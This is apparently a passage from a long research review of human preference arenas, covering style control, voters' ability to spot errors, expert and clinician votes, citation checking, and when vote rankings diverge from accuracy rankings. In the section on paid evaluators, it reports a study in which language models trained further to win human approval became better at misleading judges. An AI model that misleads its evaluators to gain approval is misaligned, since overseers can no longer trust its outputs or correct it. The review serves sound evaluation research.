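Accuracy has the largest effect in the model, but mainly at the low end. Dropping from 4 to 3 hurts a response about as much as dropping from 10 to 5. A response scored 10 beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, while a 7 beats a 3 73% of the time. Voters seem to reject bad answers fairly reliably but care much less about the difference between a good answer and a perfect one.

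A response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, a gain of 0.39 logits. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, one standard deviation makes a response roughly three times as long. The gain is enough to make up for a small loss of accuracy. Against a perfect response, one that scores 7 but is one standard deviation longer comes out 0.10 logits ahead and should win 52% of the time. A response of the same length that scores 3 should win only 29% of the time.

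Most outputs score near the top of the accuracy scale, where accuracy affects votes least. The judge gave 40% a 10 and another 16% a 9. In many battles between good models, judged accuracy therefore differs little or not at all, so style is more likely to decide the vote.

### How far to trust the accuracy scores

The small effect of accuracy near the top may partly reflect the judge's mistakes. If some outputs scored 10 are no better than some scored 7, voters have no reason to prefer them, and accuracy will seem to matter less than it does. Fradkin and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of the outputs. After grouping scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10), they estimate the judges agree on 81% of outputs. But the second judge put only 46% of the first judge's middle group in the middle. Within battles, the two judges ordered the outputs the same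 way, counting ties, 58% of the time.

These disagreements weren't significantly related to length, tables or emoji, which is some reassurance that the judge's style preferences did not distort the results. But this comparison can't detect preferences that both judges share. They may also make the same factual mistakes, since neither had a reference answer. Having experts score a sample of battles using verified references would be a better check.

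Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy. That figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. When they dropped this assumption, the model fitted about equally well, with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. A third version, which divided users into three groups, fitted better than either. It estimated that 35% of users put close to zero weight on accuracy and 17% put more than five times the average weight on it.

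The researchers don't follow individual users from one battle to the next, so they can't tell whether some people never care about accuracy or many people sometimes don't. Accuracy also counts for less on prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted, where the win rate of an answer scored 10 over one scored 7 falls from 57% to 54%. The evidence that the weight on accuracy varies widely is therefore stronger than the evidence that 16% of people ignore it.

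Tastes in style vary at least as much. A user with average tastes chooses an output with a table over the same output without one 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users prefer it without. Emoji have a small positive effect on average, but 46% of users dislike them. Users disagree less about length, and only 9% prefer shorter outputs. A style-control regression with one coefficient per feature can't represent these differences because it adjusts every vote as if the voter had average tastes.

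Positive tone had a large apparent advantage in Arena's raw win rates, but in this model it adds only 0.04 logits, enough to win 51% of the time. The two analyses classify tone differently and cover different battles. Still, much of the apparent advantage of cheerful outputs may have come from the models that wrote them or from other features of the text.

### Three readings of a style effect

If longer outputs win more votes, there are at least three possible reasons:

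- **Bias:** Voters choose answer B because its headers and bold terms look authoritative, although they learn nothing more from it.
- **Benefit to the reader:** The layout makes the explanation easier to follow, or a few extra sentences make a difficult definition clear.
- **A stand-in for content:** Longer outputs tend to contain more correct and useful points. Voters reward the points, and length gets a positive coefficient because the regression has no measure of them.

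Under the first reading, style control makes the ranking a better measure of quality. Under the second, it removes something users have good reason to value, and under the third, it removes part of the substance. The right reading may differ between features. For example, emoji seldom add information, but extra length often does.

LMSYS recognised the third possibility in 2024. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so the regression may attribute some of the answer's quality to its length. The regression probably does this in RSI Arena too, where 21% of the lowest-rated model's answers were shorter than 150 characters. Many of these were probably too short to be useful. Style control raised that model's rating by 91 points, though it still came last.

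In Fradkin and colleagues' model, length still has a large effect after accounting for judged accuracy, so it isn't just a stand-in for factual accuracy as the judge sees it. But the judge rated accuracy without regard to helpfulness, and two outputs can be equally accurate when one covers three times as much, so length could still be a stand-in for completeness.

There is also evidence that people knowingly want longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature, although the survey of their priorities didn't mention it. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and 7% asked for shorter or more concise ones. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. This link between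 comments and ratings is hard to explain as an unconscious reaction to appearance, though wanting more detail doesn't prove that it helps.

Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies on learning materials, which found that headings, emphasis and similar formatting cues helped people remember and apply what they had read. Formatting may plausibly help arena voters too, but the meta-analysis did not measure this, since its participants were studying a text rather than choosing between two.

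### The same words, shown differently

The best evidence that presentation alone can change votes comes from a software problem on compar:IA. In March 2026, the platform began reusing stored answers to save money. When a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the software randomly chose between generating a new answer and replaying an old one. It was supposed to display old answers gradually, like new ones, but a flaw made most of them appear almost at once.

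Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this as a natural experiment. When voters picked a winner, a replay was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win than a new answer from the same model to the same prompt. The 265 stored texts that had received such votes in both forms won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

Voters explained these choices in terms of content. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, although the words were identical. So a voter's stated reason is weak evidence of what decided the vote. The experiment tested delivery, not length or Markdown. The effect could also be smaller on ordinary questions, because ten frequently repeated prompts accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for replay.

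Even this result doesn't completely separate bias from benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that voters may give credit for visible effort, which would be a bias, or that text is easier to follow when it unfolds gradually, which would be a benefit. Easier reading might explain why voters found the text more complete, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they more often judged the same statements correct.

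Their study also shows how a regression coefficient can mislead. Scale AI included loading time in its style control, found that slower outputs won more often, and suggested that users might take a long wait as a sign of thorough work. Chen and colleagues looked at delays caused by congestion, which were unrelated to the answer's content. Among answers that appeared gradually, they found no detectable advantage for slower ones and could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points when the wait doubled. The arenas differ, but most likely loading time on Scale AI's arena was a proxy for something else, such as how long a model had reasoned.

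### Experiments that could separate the readings

Natural accidents like this are rare, but an arena could run similar experiments deliberately. In the simplest, it would remove the Markdown from an output in a random half of battles and compare the votes. If formatted answers win only because their content is better, removing the formatting should make no difference. The plain version would win less often if voters are biased toward formatting, but also if formatting helps them, so telling these apart requires measuring what readers gain from each version. For example, researchers could show people one version of an explanation of p-values and then ask them to interpret a new result.

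| Reading | Votes when only the formatting changes | Readers' understanding when only the formatting changes | Style coefficient after measuring content well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Change | Stays the same | Remains |
| Benefit to the reader | Change | Improves with better formatting | Remains |
| Stand-in for content | Stay the same | Stays the same | Shrinks towards zero |

Length is harder to test because adding words usually adds content. One solution is to compare three versions of each output: the original, one padded with repetition, and one expanded with new, correct points. If the padded version beats the original even though readers understand no more from it, voters are biased towards length. If only the expanded version beats the original, longer outputs have been winning votes because of their extra content.

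The last column of the table needs no new votes. Experts could score a sample of existing battles for correctness and completeness, and researchers could add those scores to the regression. This is cheaper than an experiment but less conclusive, because any quality the experts didn't measure could still bias the style coefficients.

In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and Markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

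### An adjusted vote is still a vote

Style control makes an arena rating less dependent on four visible features. The rating still doesn't measure fidelity to a reference answer, because the regression doesn't compare outputs with one. Suppose two models explain p = 0.03 in answers of the same length and layout, but only one defines the p-value correctly. Every style difference z is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing. If voters miss the error and split evenly, the models tie, whereas a rater with the reference answer would rate the correct answer higher.

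The adjusted strength still includes every preference that the four features don't capture. On compar:IA, one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary went with 17% better odds of winning, even after Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for length and formatting. Adding more controls doesn't solve the problem, because some will also remove the effect of substance. An output that preserves ten points of a reference usually has to be longer than one that preserves three. The extra points raise its fidelity rating, but style control discounts part of the votes they earned.

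Adjusting rankings for style has so far not made them agree better with tests that have known answers, as it should if it mainly removed bias. Zilinskas and colleagues compared compar:IA's rankings with seven measures of capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven measures, though each difference was within the margin of error. In the first stage of RSI Arena, the correlation between votes and benchmark progress was 0.73 before adjustment and 0.72 after.

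## Whether voters can recognise a correct answer

Style control can't make voters notice mistakes. A vote reliably favours the correct output only if the voter notices what is wrong with the other output and minds the mistake enough to vote against it.

### Indifference and inability

We can't tell from votes alone whether people miss errors or don't mind them. Suppose one of two outputs contains an error. A voter detects it with probability d, and a voter who detects it votes against that output with probability c. If everyone else picks at random, the correct output wins with probability ½ + dc/2. It therefore wins 60% of the time whether everyone notices the error and a fifth of them mind it, or only a fifth notice it and all of those mind it. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, but this group could therefore include people who cared about accuracy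 and couldn't judge it.

A voter may also be careless, missing an error they could have found by reading more slowly or looking something up. Asking people to judge accuracy alone should help if they were indifferent to it, and paying them to be right should help if they were careless. If they were unable to check, they need more time, expertise, tools or a reference answer.

### Planted errors

The best-known experiment on this is in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023). They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but written in the style of a person still learning English. Each came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. They then checked the answers by hand and revised those that lacked the intended flaws.

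A crowd of 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged all 5,280 pairings. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200. They held a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. The table shows the Elo ratings for seven of the versions.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
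| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 1,138 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1,029 |

The crowd rated every long version with factual errors above both the ungrammatical version and the short one. The paper is known for this result, which describes the crowd much better than the experts. The experts rated the version with several major errors far below both. Of the versions with factual errors, they rated only the one with a single minor error above both. Against the version with several major errors, the correct answer had an expected score of 59% with the crowd and 83% with the experts, counting a tie as half a win. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so the smaller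 gaps between their ratings may be noise.

Wu and Aji also had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, the crowd gave the short correct answer 963 points and the short answer with several major errors 955, while the experts gave them 1,040 and 787. The crowd's nearly equal scores suggest that it missed the errors, rather than noticing them but caring more about length or grammar.

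Caring less about accuracy than about other qualities therefore can't explain the crowd's votes. The workers probably didn't read closely, since the site made them wait only 20 seconds before submitting, and two long answers take most people more than half a minute to read. Inability to recognise errors is not a convincing explanation, because some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga, which most adults would find odd if they read it. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, so their advantage may owe more to care than to knowledge.

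Unlike these workers, Arena's visitors ask their own questions, and nobody pays them to finish quickly. They may read more carefully, but they may also know less about the subject.

### Evaluators paid to be right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave participants a financial reason to be careful. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions about a long passage. Each reader saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice between them with an argument for it. Readers had three minutes and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves, and they also earned more for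 a correct verdict.

The readers misjudged 41–43% of the answers (guessing would have given 50%), and the students misjudged 31% of the programs. Error rates were higher for models the researchers had trained further to win human approval, at 48–59% for the readers and 46% for the students.

These people had a reason to care about accuracy and still failed, so their main problem was that they could not judge the answers in the time they had. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. People without a time limit had established the right answers from the same text. The models were small and are now old, but three minutes would be no more adequate for checking a newer model, whose mistakes are likely to be less obvious.

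More time might not have helped people judge medical advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* reports that participants in a 2024 study rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. The participants rated validity directly, so their ratings can't simply reflect a preference for some other quality. When ten specialists reviewed answers to scholarly questions for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five raised concerns about statements that sounded plausible but would mislead a non-expert.

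### Citations that support nothing

Citations could make answers easier to check, since a voter can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. Arena studied how voters respond to citations using 12,652 votes from March to May 2025 on Search Arena, its platform for models that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a language model then compared each claim with the web page cited for it and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

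The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On the scale used for style control, either would raise an output's chance of winning against an equally strong rival from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. So voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, and most of them presumably didn't open the links.

The data are correlational, though, and an output with more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, so some voters may have been rewarding the extra claims. The irrelevant group also includes inferences that depart only subtly from the source, which a voter could miss even after reading it. Votes on Search Arena were also far from random. On 100 examples, three expert annotators agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

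Researchers voting on scientific questions seem to treat citations differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training for the task. For each question, two models receive the same passages from up to 30 papers and write answers with citations. The platform removes Markdown formatting before the vote.

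| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, a bad citation loses an answer about as many votes as a good one gains it. This is the best evidence that expert voters can check something that ordinary voters don't. But the platforms differ in more than expertise: SciArena's voters also had training, its answers had a uniform layout, and a different language model labelled the citations. Nobody has shown the same cited answers to both groups.

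The result for citation count is less stable. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for the amount of unique content in each answer and the variety of its sources. With these controls, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. They also analysed 169 votes by 31 PhD-level annotators on another set of scientific answers. There, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points per standard deviation. Noticing such a mismatch takes care more than expertise, since anyone can compare the citations with the list. The same annotators favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, and Hou and colleagues warn that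 experts, too, can judge citations lazily.

### When experts vote

An expert's vote is more informative if the expert can recognise errors in the answer. SciArena tested this indirectly by having a second researcher from a closely related field judge 400 comparisons, and the two researchers agreed 82% of the time. When researchers judged their own earlier examples again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time, so most of the disagreement between experts probably reflects lasting differences in judgment.

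Three SciArena authors also reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They considered 12 wrong and another 23 debatable, and gave no verdict on 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. So even professional researchers couldn't judge roughly one in nine comparisons on topics they had not chosen.

Comparing people's votes with their own accuracy scores can separate indifference to accuracy from inability to judge it. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored outputs from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. If a clinician scores one output as more accurate but votes for the other, they noticed the difference and gave something else more weight. A clinician who gives the less accurate output the higher accuracy score has failed to recognise which one is more accurate.

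The clinicians gave 86.9% of the outputs on questions about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) a failing score for accuracy. But differences in accuracy and harmlessness explained slightly less of their voting than "surface" features did. Elhassan and colleagues read this as a sign that preference is a poor guide to safety. However, the surface features include the clinicians' ratings of completeness, as well as length and clarity. A medical answer that omits a warning sign is incomplete and possibly dangerous, so completeness is hardly a matter of style.

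They also report that in a substantial fraction of votes, the chosen output was no safer than the other. This includes ties, where a clinician has good reason to choose the clearer answer. The researchers reverse any vote that contradicts the clinician's own score for accuracy or harmlessness, then refit the ranking. This corrects votes where the clinician recognised the more accurate or safer answer but chose the other, but it can't correct votes where the clinician failed to recognise it, because the scores come from the person who voted.

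The reasons clinicians give for their votes suggest the same thing. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes and explained 153 of them. About a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may have mentioned accuracy less often because both outputs were accurate. Some caught errors that a lay voter would almost certainly miss. One recognised a neurofibrillary tangle, a protein deposit typical of Alzheimer's disease, and voted against the model that had described a balloon-shaped structure instead.

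### Ideas and long reports

Expertise helps less when there is nothing to check an answer against. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare research proposals written by AI systems. The two proposals in each comparison drew on the same titles and abstracts, and the platform matched judges to topics they knew. At least two experts independently reviewed 3,888 of the comparisons.

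| Quality judged | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 56.8% |
| Significance | 56.5% |
| Specificity | 55.9% |
| Novelty | 54.4% |
| Feasibility | 53.8% |

Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was about 0.6 for all five, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha can be higher than the raw percentages here only if it counts a win versus a draw as a smaller disagreement than two opposite winners, so most of the disagreements were probably between a win and a draw.

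Agreement was lowest on feasibility and novelty, though only by about three points. Both depend on facts the experts didn't have. Nobody had tried the proposals to see whether they worked, and the experts had to judge whether a proposal had already been published without consulting any papers beyond those provided.

The resulting leaderboard was still very stable. When the researchers recomputed it from random halves of the panel, its average rank correlation with the full version was 0.98. Averaging many votes removes random differences between experts, but not errors that most of them share. If computer scientists tend to overrate ideas that sound feasible, every half of the panel would overrate the same systems.

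*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which presentation can hide errors especially well. Users upload a dataset with a question about it, and two AI agents each produce a complete analysis, in reports that average 13 pages and ten figures. Users know their own data but may not know the statistics needed to check the analysis.

Three LLM judges evaluated 500 of the 2,038 comparisons. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report had better figures while the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (40.5%), while the judges chose it 68–78% of the time.

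With only 37 pairs, the true figure for users could be between about 26% and 57%, so it isn't clear that good charts outweighed correctness. The comparison with the judges is also partly circular, because the same judges decided which report was more correct. They had no reference solution, and LLM judges without one are unreliable on questions they can't answer themselves. Statisticians would need to check the pairs to confirm the result.

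If the judges were right, users who disagreed with them seem more likely to have missed errors than to have not cared about accuracy. Users gave reasons for 1,751 votes, citing accuracy in 48.5% of them and better charts in 31.8%. One disputed comparison involved survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event such as death to occur. A user could easily miss a mistake here, because an attractive survival curve looks just as convincing when the method behind it is wrong. All three judges preferred the same report. Two of them explained that it allowed for people whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended, and that it avoided treating a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

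### What an ordinary voter can check

Many requests to chatbots don't require voters to recognise a correct answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of which concerned recommendations, feelings or general questions about politics and morals. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, but nine of those had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up.

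Code is easier to check if the voter can run it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, an arena that runs both models' programs and lets users try them out. In one example, two versions of a photo-gallery website look equally reasonable as code, but only one displays a working gallery. Most LLM judges matched human votes better when they could see the results of running the code, but the researchers didn't test whether running it improves the human votes.

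Running a program also shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tries. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs. A program can pass such tests and still fail on an empty list or a very large number.

| Request | What an ordinary voter can check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A poem or a personal letter | Whether it suits their taste and purpose | Little |
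| A website or a game | How it looks and behaves | Security flaws, failures in unusual situations |
| An algorithm | Whether it passes a few simple tests | Errors on other inputs |
| An answer with citations | Whether the sources exist and support it, if they open them | Important sources that the answer omits |
| A medical or legal fact | Little without looking it up | A plausible error |
| A long statistical report | Whether the charts and explanations are clear | A wrong method or an unjustified conclusion |

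For requests near the top of the table, the voter is often the best judge available, and a reference answer would add little. Near the bottom, even a voter who cares only about accuracy has to judge by how convincing each output seems. Most arenas don't let people record that they couldn't tell which answer was right. SciArena's reviewers could set aside the 17 comparisons they didn't understand, but an Arena visitor in the same position has to pick a winner, press "tie" or leave without voting.

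## When the two rankings agree and when they reverse

Voters who miss many errors can still rank models in the right order, as long as their mistakes don't consistently help the weaker models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this idea with an LLM judge in place of voters. On each of five benchmarks with known answers, they ranked models once by the share of questions answered correctly and once by the judge's pairwise comparisons, made without the answer key.

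### Agreement on questions with known answers

The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level problems (GPQA Diamond), hard questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write an answer. The judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, picked one of two answers to each question, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned its choices into a ranking.

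| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models in opposite order | Share | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 4 of 66 | 6% | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 26 of 351 | 7% | 0.85 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 6 of 78 | 8% | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 4 of 45 | 9% | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 11 or 12 of 55 | 20–22% | 0.56–0.60 |

The SimpleQA figure is a range because the paper is slightly inconsistent, giving 20% in the text and a τ of 0.56 in the appendix. The abstract overstates the result by reporting a Spearman correlation above 0.9 without making an exception for SimpleQA. Each reversed pair adds at least 2 to the sum of squared rank differences, so with eleven reversed pairs among eleven models, ρ can be at most 1 − 6 × 22/1,320 = 0.9. Remeli and Hardt's conference slides give a τ above 0.79 for "all benchmarks", but that is the average of the five. The agreement is therefore strong on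 four benchmarks and moderate on SimpleQA.

SimpleQA was also the benchmark on which the judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored lowest when it took the test itself, answering only 4.9% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3, which answered 59.3% correctly, reached a τ of 0.82 as a judge on the same benchmark. Two other weak judges did much worse than gpt-oss-20b, with a τ of 0.16 for Microsoft's phi-4 and 0.24 for Google's gemma-3-27b-it. Two unrelated rankings of eleven models would reach a τ of at least 0.16 about a quarter of the time.

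The researchers compared this method with direct grading, in which the judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it is correct, again without the key. On SimpleQA, direct grading by gpt-oss-20b put 38.2% of model pairs in the opposite order, almost twice as many as its comparisons did. A judge that can't determine whether an answer is correct may still identify the more plausible of two. But Gemma's direct grades produced a better ranking than its comparisons (0.67 against 0.24), and across all five benchmarks the two methods worked about equally well with the stronger judges.

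### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness could not settle the choice. A little algebra shows why the ranking can survive this. Suppose that when only one answer is correct, the judge picks it with probability r, and that otherwise the judge flips a coin. If models K and L answer shares p_K and p_L of the questions correctly, then

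P(K wins) = ½ + (r − ½)(p_K − p_L)

This works because the share of questions that only K gets right, minus the share that only L gets right, always equals p_K − p_L. If r = 0.7 and the models are 80% and 70% accurate, K wins 52% of the comparisons. The lead is small, but K ranks first with enough comparisons, and the same holds for any r above ½. Remeli and Hardt find it "almost paradoxical" that one can rank models by accuracy without knowing how accurate any of them is, but the formula mostly explains how this is possible.

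The weak assumption is that the judge picks at random when correctness doesn't decide, which happens in 58% of the comparisons. If the judge leans toward L instead, the ranking can reverse. In the example, L would overtake K if it won 3.4 percentage points more than half of those comparisons. If K were only one point more accurate than L, a third of a percentage point would be enough.

In this experiment the lean helped the better models. The average τ was still 0.68 when the researchers used only the comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. They traced part of this to "echo", in which a model gives its final answer but keeps going, repeating a phrase or inventing further questions and answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers had an echo. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 98% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

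To test whether echo itself changed the judge's choice, the researchers took 500 pairs of answers that had no echo. The judge, this time o3, chose the first answer 65% of the time. Adding an echo to the first answer lowered that share to 29%, and adding one to the second raised it to 81%. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, adding an echo had no detectable effect.

Echo doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct, but weaker models do it more, so penalising it improves the ranking. The penalty probably can't help order the leading models, because they rarely fail to stop. Those models may still differ in subtler ways when they all get a question right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had LLM judges compare only correct solutions to easy problems, then used the results to predict how 16 models would do on harder ones. The average squared error was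 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous generation. Predictions from simple features such as length did not reliably beat that baseline, so the judges were responding to more than surface style.

But the method failed in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Judges greatly underestimated these models' mathematical ability, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released at the same time. Judges can thus go wrong when they rely on signs of quality from an earlier generation of models. These judges also saw each model's reasoning, and hiding it raised their error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Someone who sees only the final answer therefore has less evidence to judge by.

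### What the agreement leaves open

Remeli and Hardt asked the judge to pick the answer it was more confident "answers the question correctly", whereas voters in an arena choose their own standard. The experiment shows that pairwise comparisons can recover an accuracy ranking when the judge is trying to judge accuracy. Because no people voted in it, it doesn't establish that voters try to judge accuracy or would succeed if they did. The instruction may also explain why correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own developer's models changed the rankings only slightly.

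The choice of models also made agreement easier. The candidates ranged from models with about a billion parameters or fewer to Claude Opus 4, and the researchers dropped one model whenever two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. Dropping these models had little effect on GSM8K, where restoring them raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82. The wide range of ability probably mattered more, because almost any sensible method will rank a leading model above a tiny one.

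The experiment could also understate how well the two methods agree. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the accuracy ranking came from the multiple-choice versions, while the judge compared free-form answers, and some models may be better at one format than the other.

### Preferences that did not track knowledge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which an LLM judge compares each model's output with one from an early version of GPT-4. They checked its scores against SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 benchmarks that have known answers and measure world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

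The two rankings conflict most clearly on six versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers trained three versions on different sets of example conversations (Tulu, Magpie and UltraChat), then produced the other three by training each of these further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Version | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
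| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + preferences | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie + preferences | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat + preferences | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The version with the highest knowledge score has the lowest Arena-Hard-Auto score. Of the 15 pairs of versions, 11 are in opposite order on knowledge and Arena-Hard-Auto (τ = −0.47), and nine are in opposite order on safety and Arena-Hard-Auto. However, all six versions share the same underlying model, so their knowledge scores differ by at most about four points, while their Arena-Hard-Auto scores range from 4 to 41.

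Among eight leading models, the conflict was much milder. HELM and LiveBench, which both use questions with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Chatbot Arena's human votes had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, while Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge, had only 0.40 and 0.51. The human ranking was therefore closer than the LLM judge's to the rankings based on known answers. With only eight models, though, a correlation of 0.65 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

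Feuer and colleagues also examined what judges rewarded by having them score each output on five criteria and then overall. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, since a judge that favours an output may give it high marks on every criterion. Altering the outputs is a better test. When the researchers changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, its score fell by 13%. When they had another model rewrite the answers sarcastically, the score fell by 96%. Sarcasm is the larger change, because it affects every sentence, while one false statement leaves most of a long answer intact. Even so, a judge that scored mainly on correctness would have penalised the errors more.

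The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Remeli and Hardt | Feuer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge saw | One correct answer | Mostly open-ended |
| Judge's instruction | Pick the answer more likely to be correct | Pick the better output |
| Where accuracy was measured | On the same questions | On other benchmarks |
| Models | From very weak to very strong | Mostly versions of one small model |

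Each difference makes agreement more likely in the first study and disagreement more likely in the second, so the results don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. Having one judge compare the same pairs of outputs under each instruction would at least isolate the effect of the wording.

### The condition for a reversal

A simple model shows how these factors combine. Suppose a language model's strength in the votes is

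S = a·q + w·s

where q is the quality of its outputs, s is the appeal of their style, and a and w are the weights that voters give to each. If K has higher quality than L, the difference in strength is

S_K − S_L = a(q_K − q_L) + w(s_K − s_L)

The quality term is positive. L can come first in the votes only if the style term is negative and larger in size. In other words, L must have the more appealing style, and

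w·|Δs| > a·|Δq|

where Δs and Δq are the differences in style and quality. A reference-based ranking that measured quality perfectly would put K first, so the two rankings reverse exactly when this condition holds.

If the better model also writes in the style voters prefer, the two rankings agree, however much voters care about style. This may be the usual case. On compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's rating and how heavily it formats its answers. That figure is partly circular, since the rating comes from votes that formatting may have influenced. In the Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues found that models with higher benchmark scores were more popular, and that about half of this association disappeared after accounting for response characteristics, as one would expect if more capable models also write more accurate and better-formatted answers.

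The condition also explains why the range of models matters. Suppose quality and style are unrelated across models and both follow a normal distribution. Let R be the standard deviation of w·s divided by that of a·q. The expected share of model pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order is then arctan(R)/π.

| Spread in quality (logits) | Spread in style (logits) | R | Pairs in opposite order |
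|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 31% |

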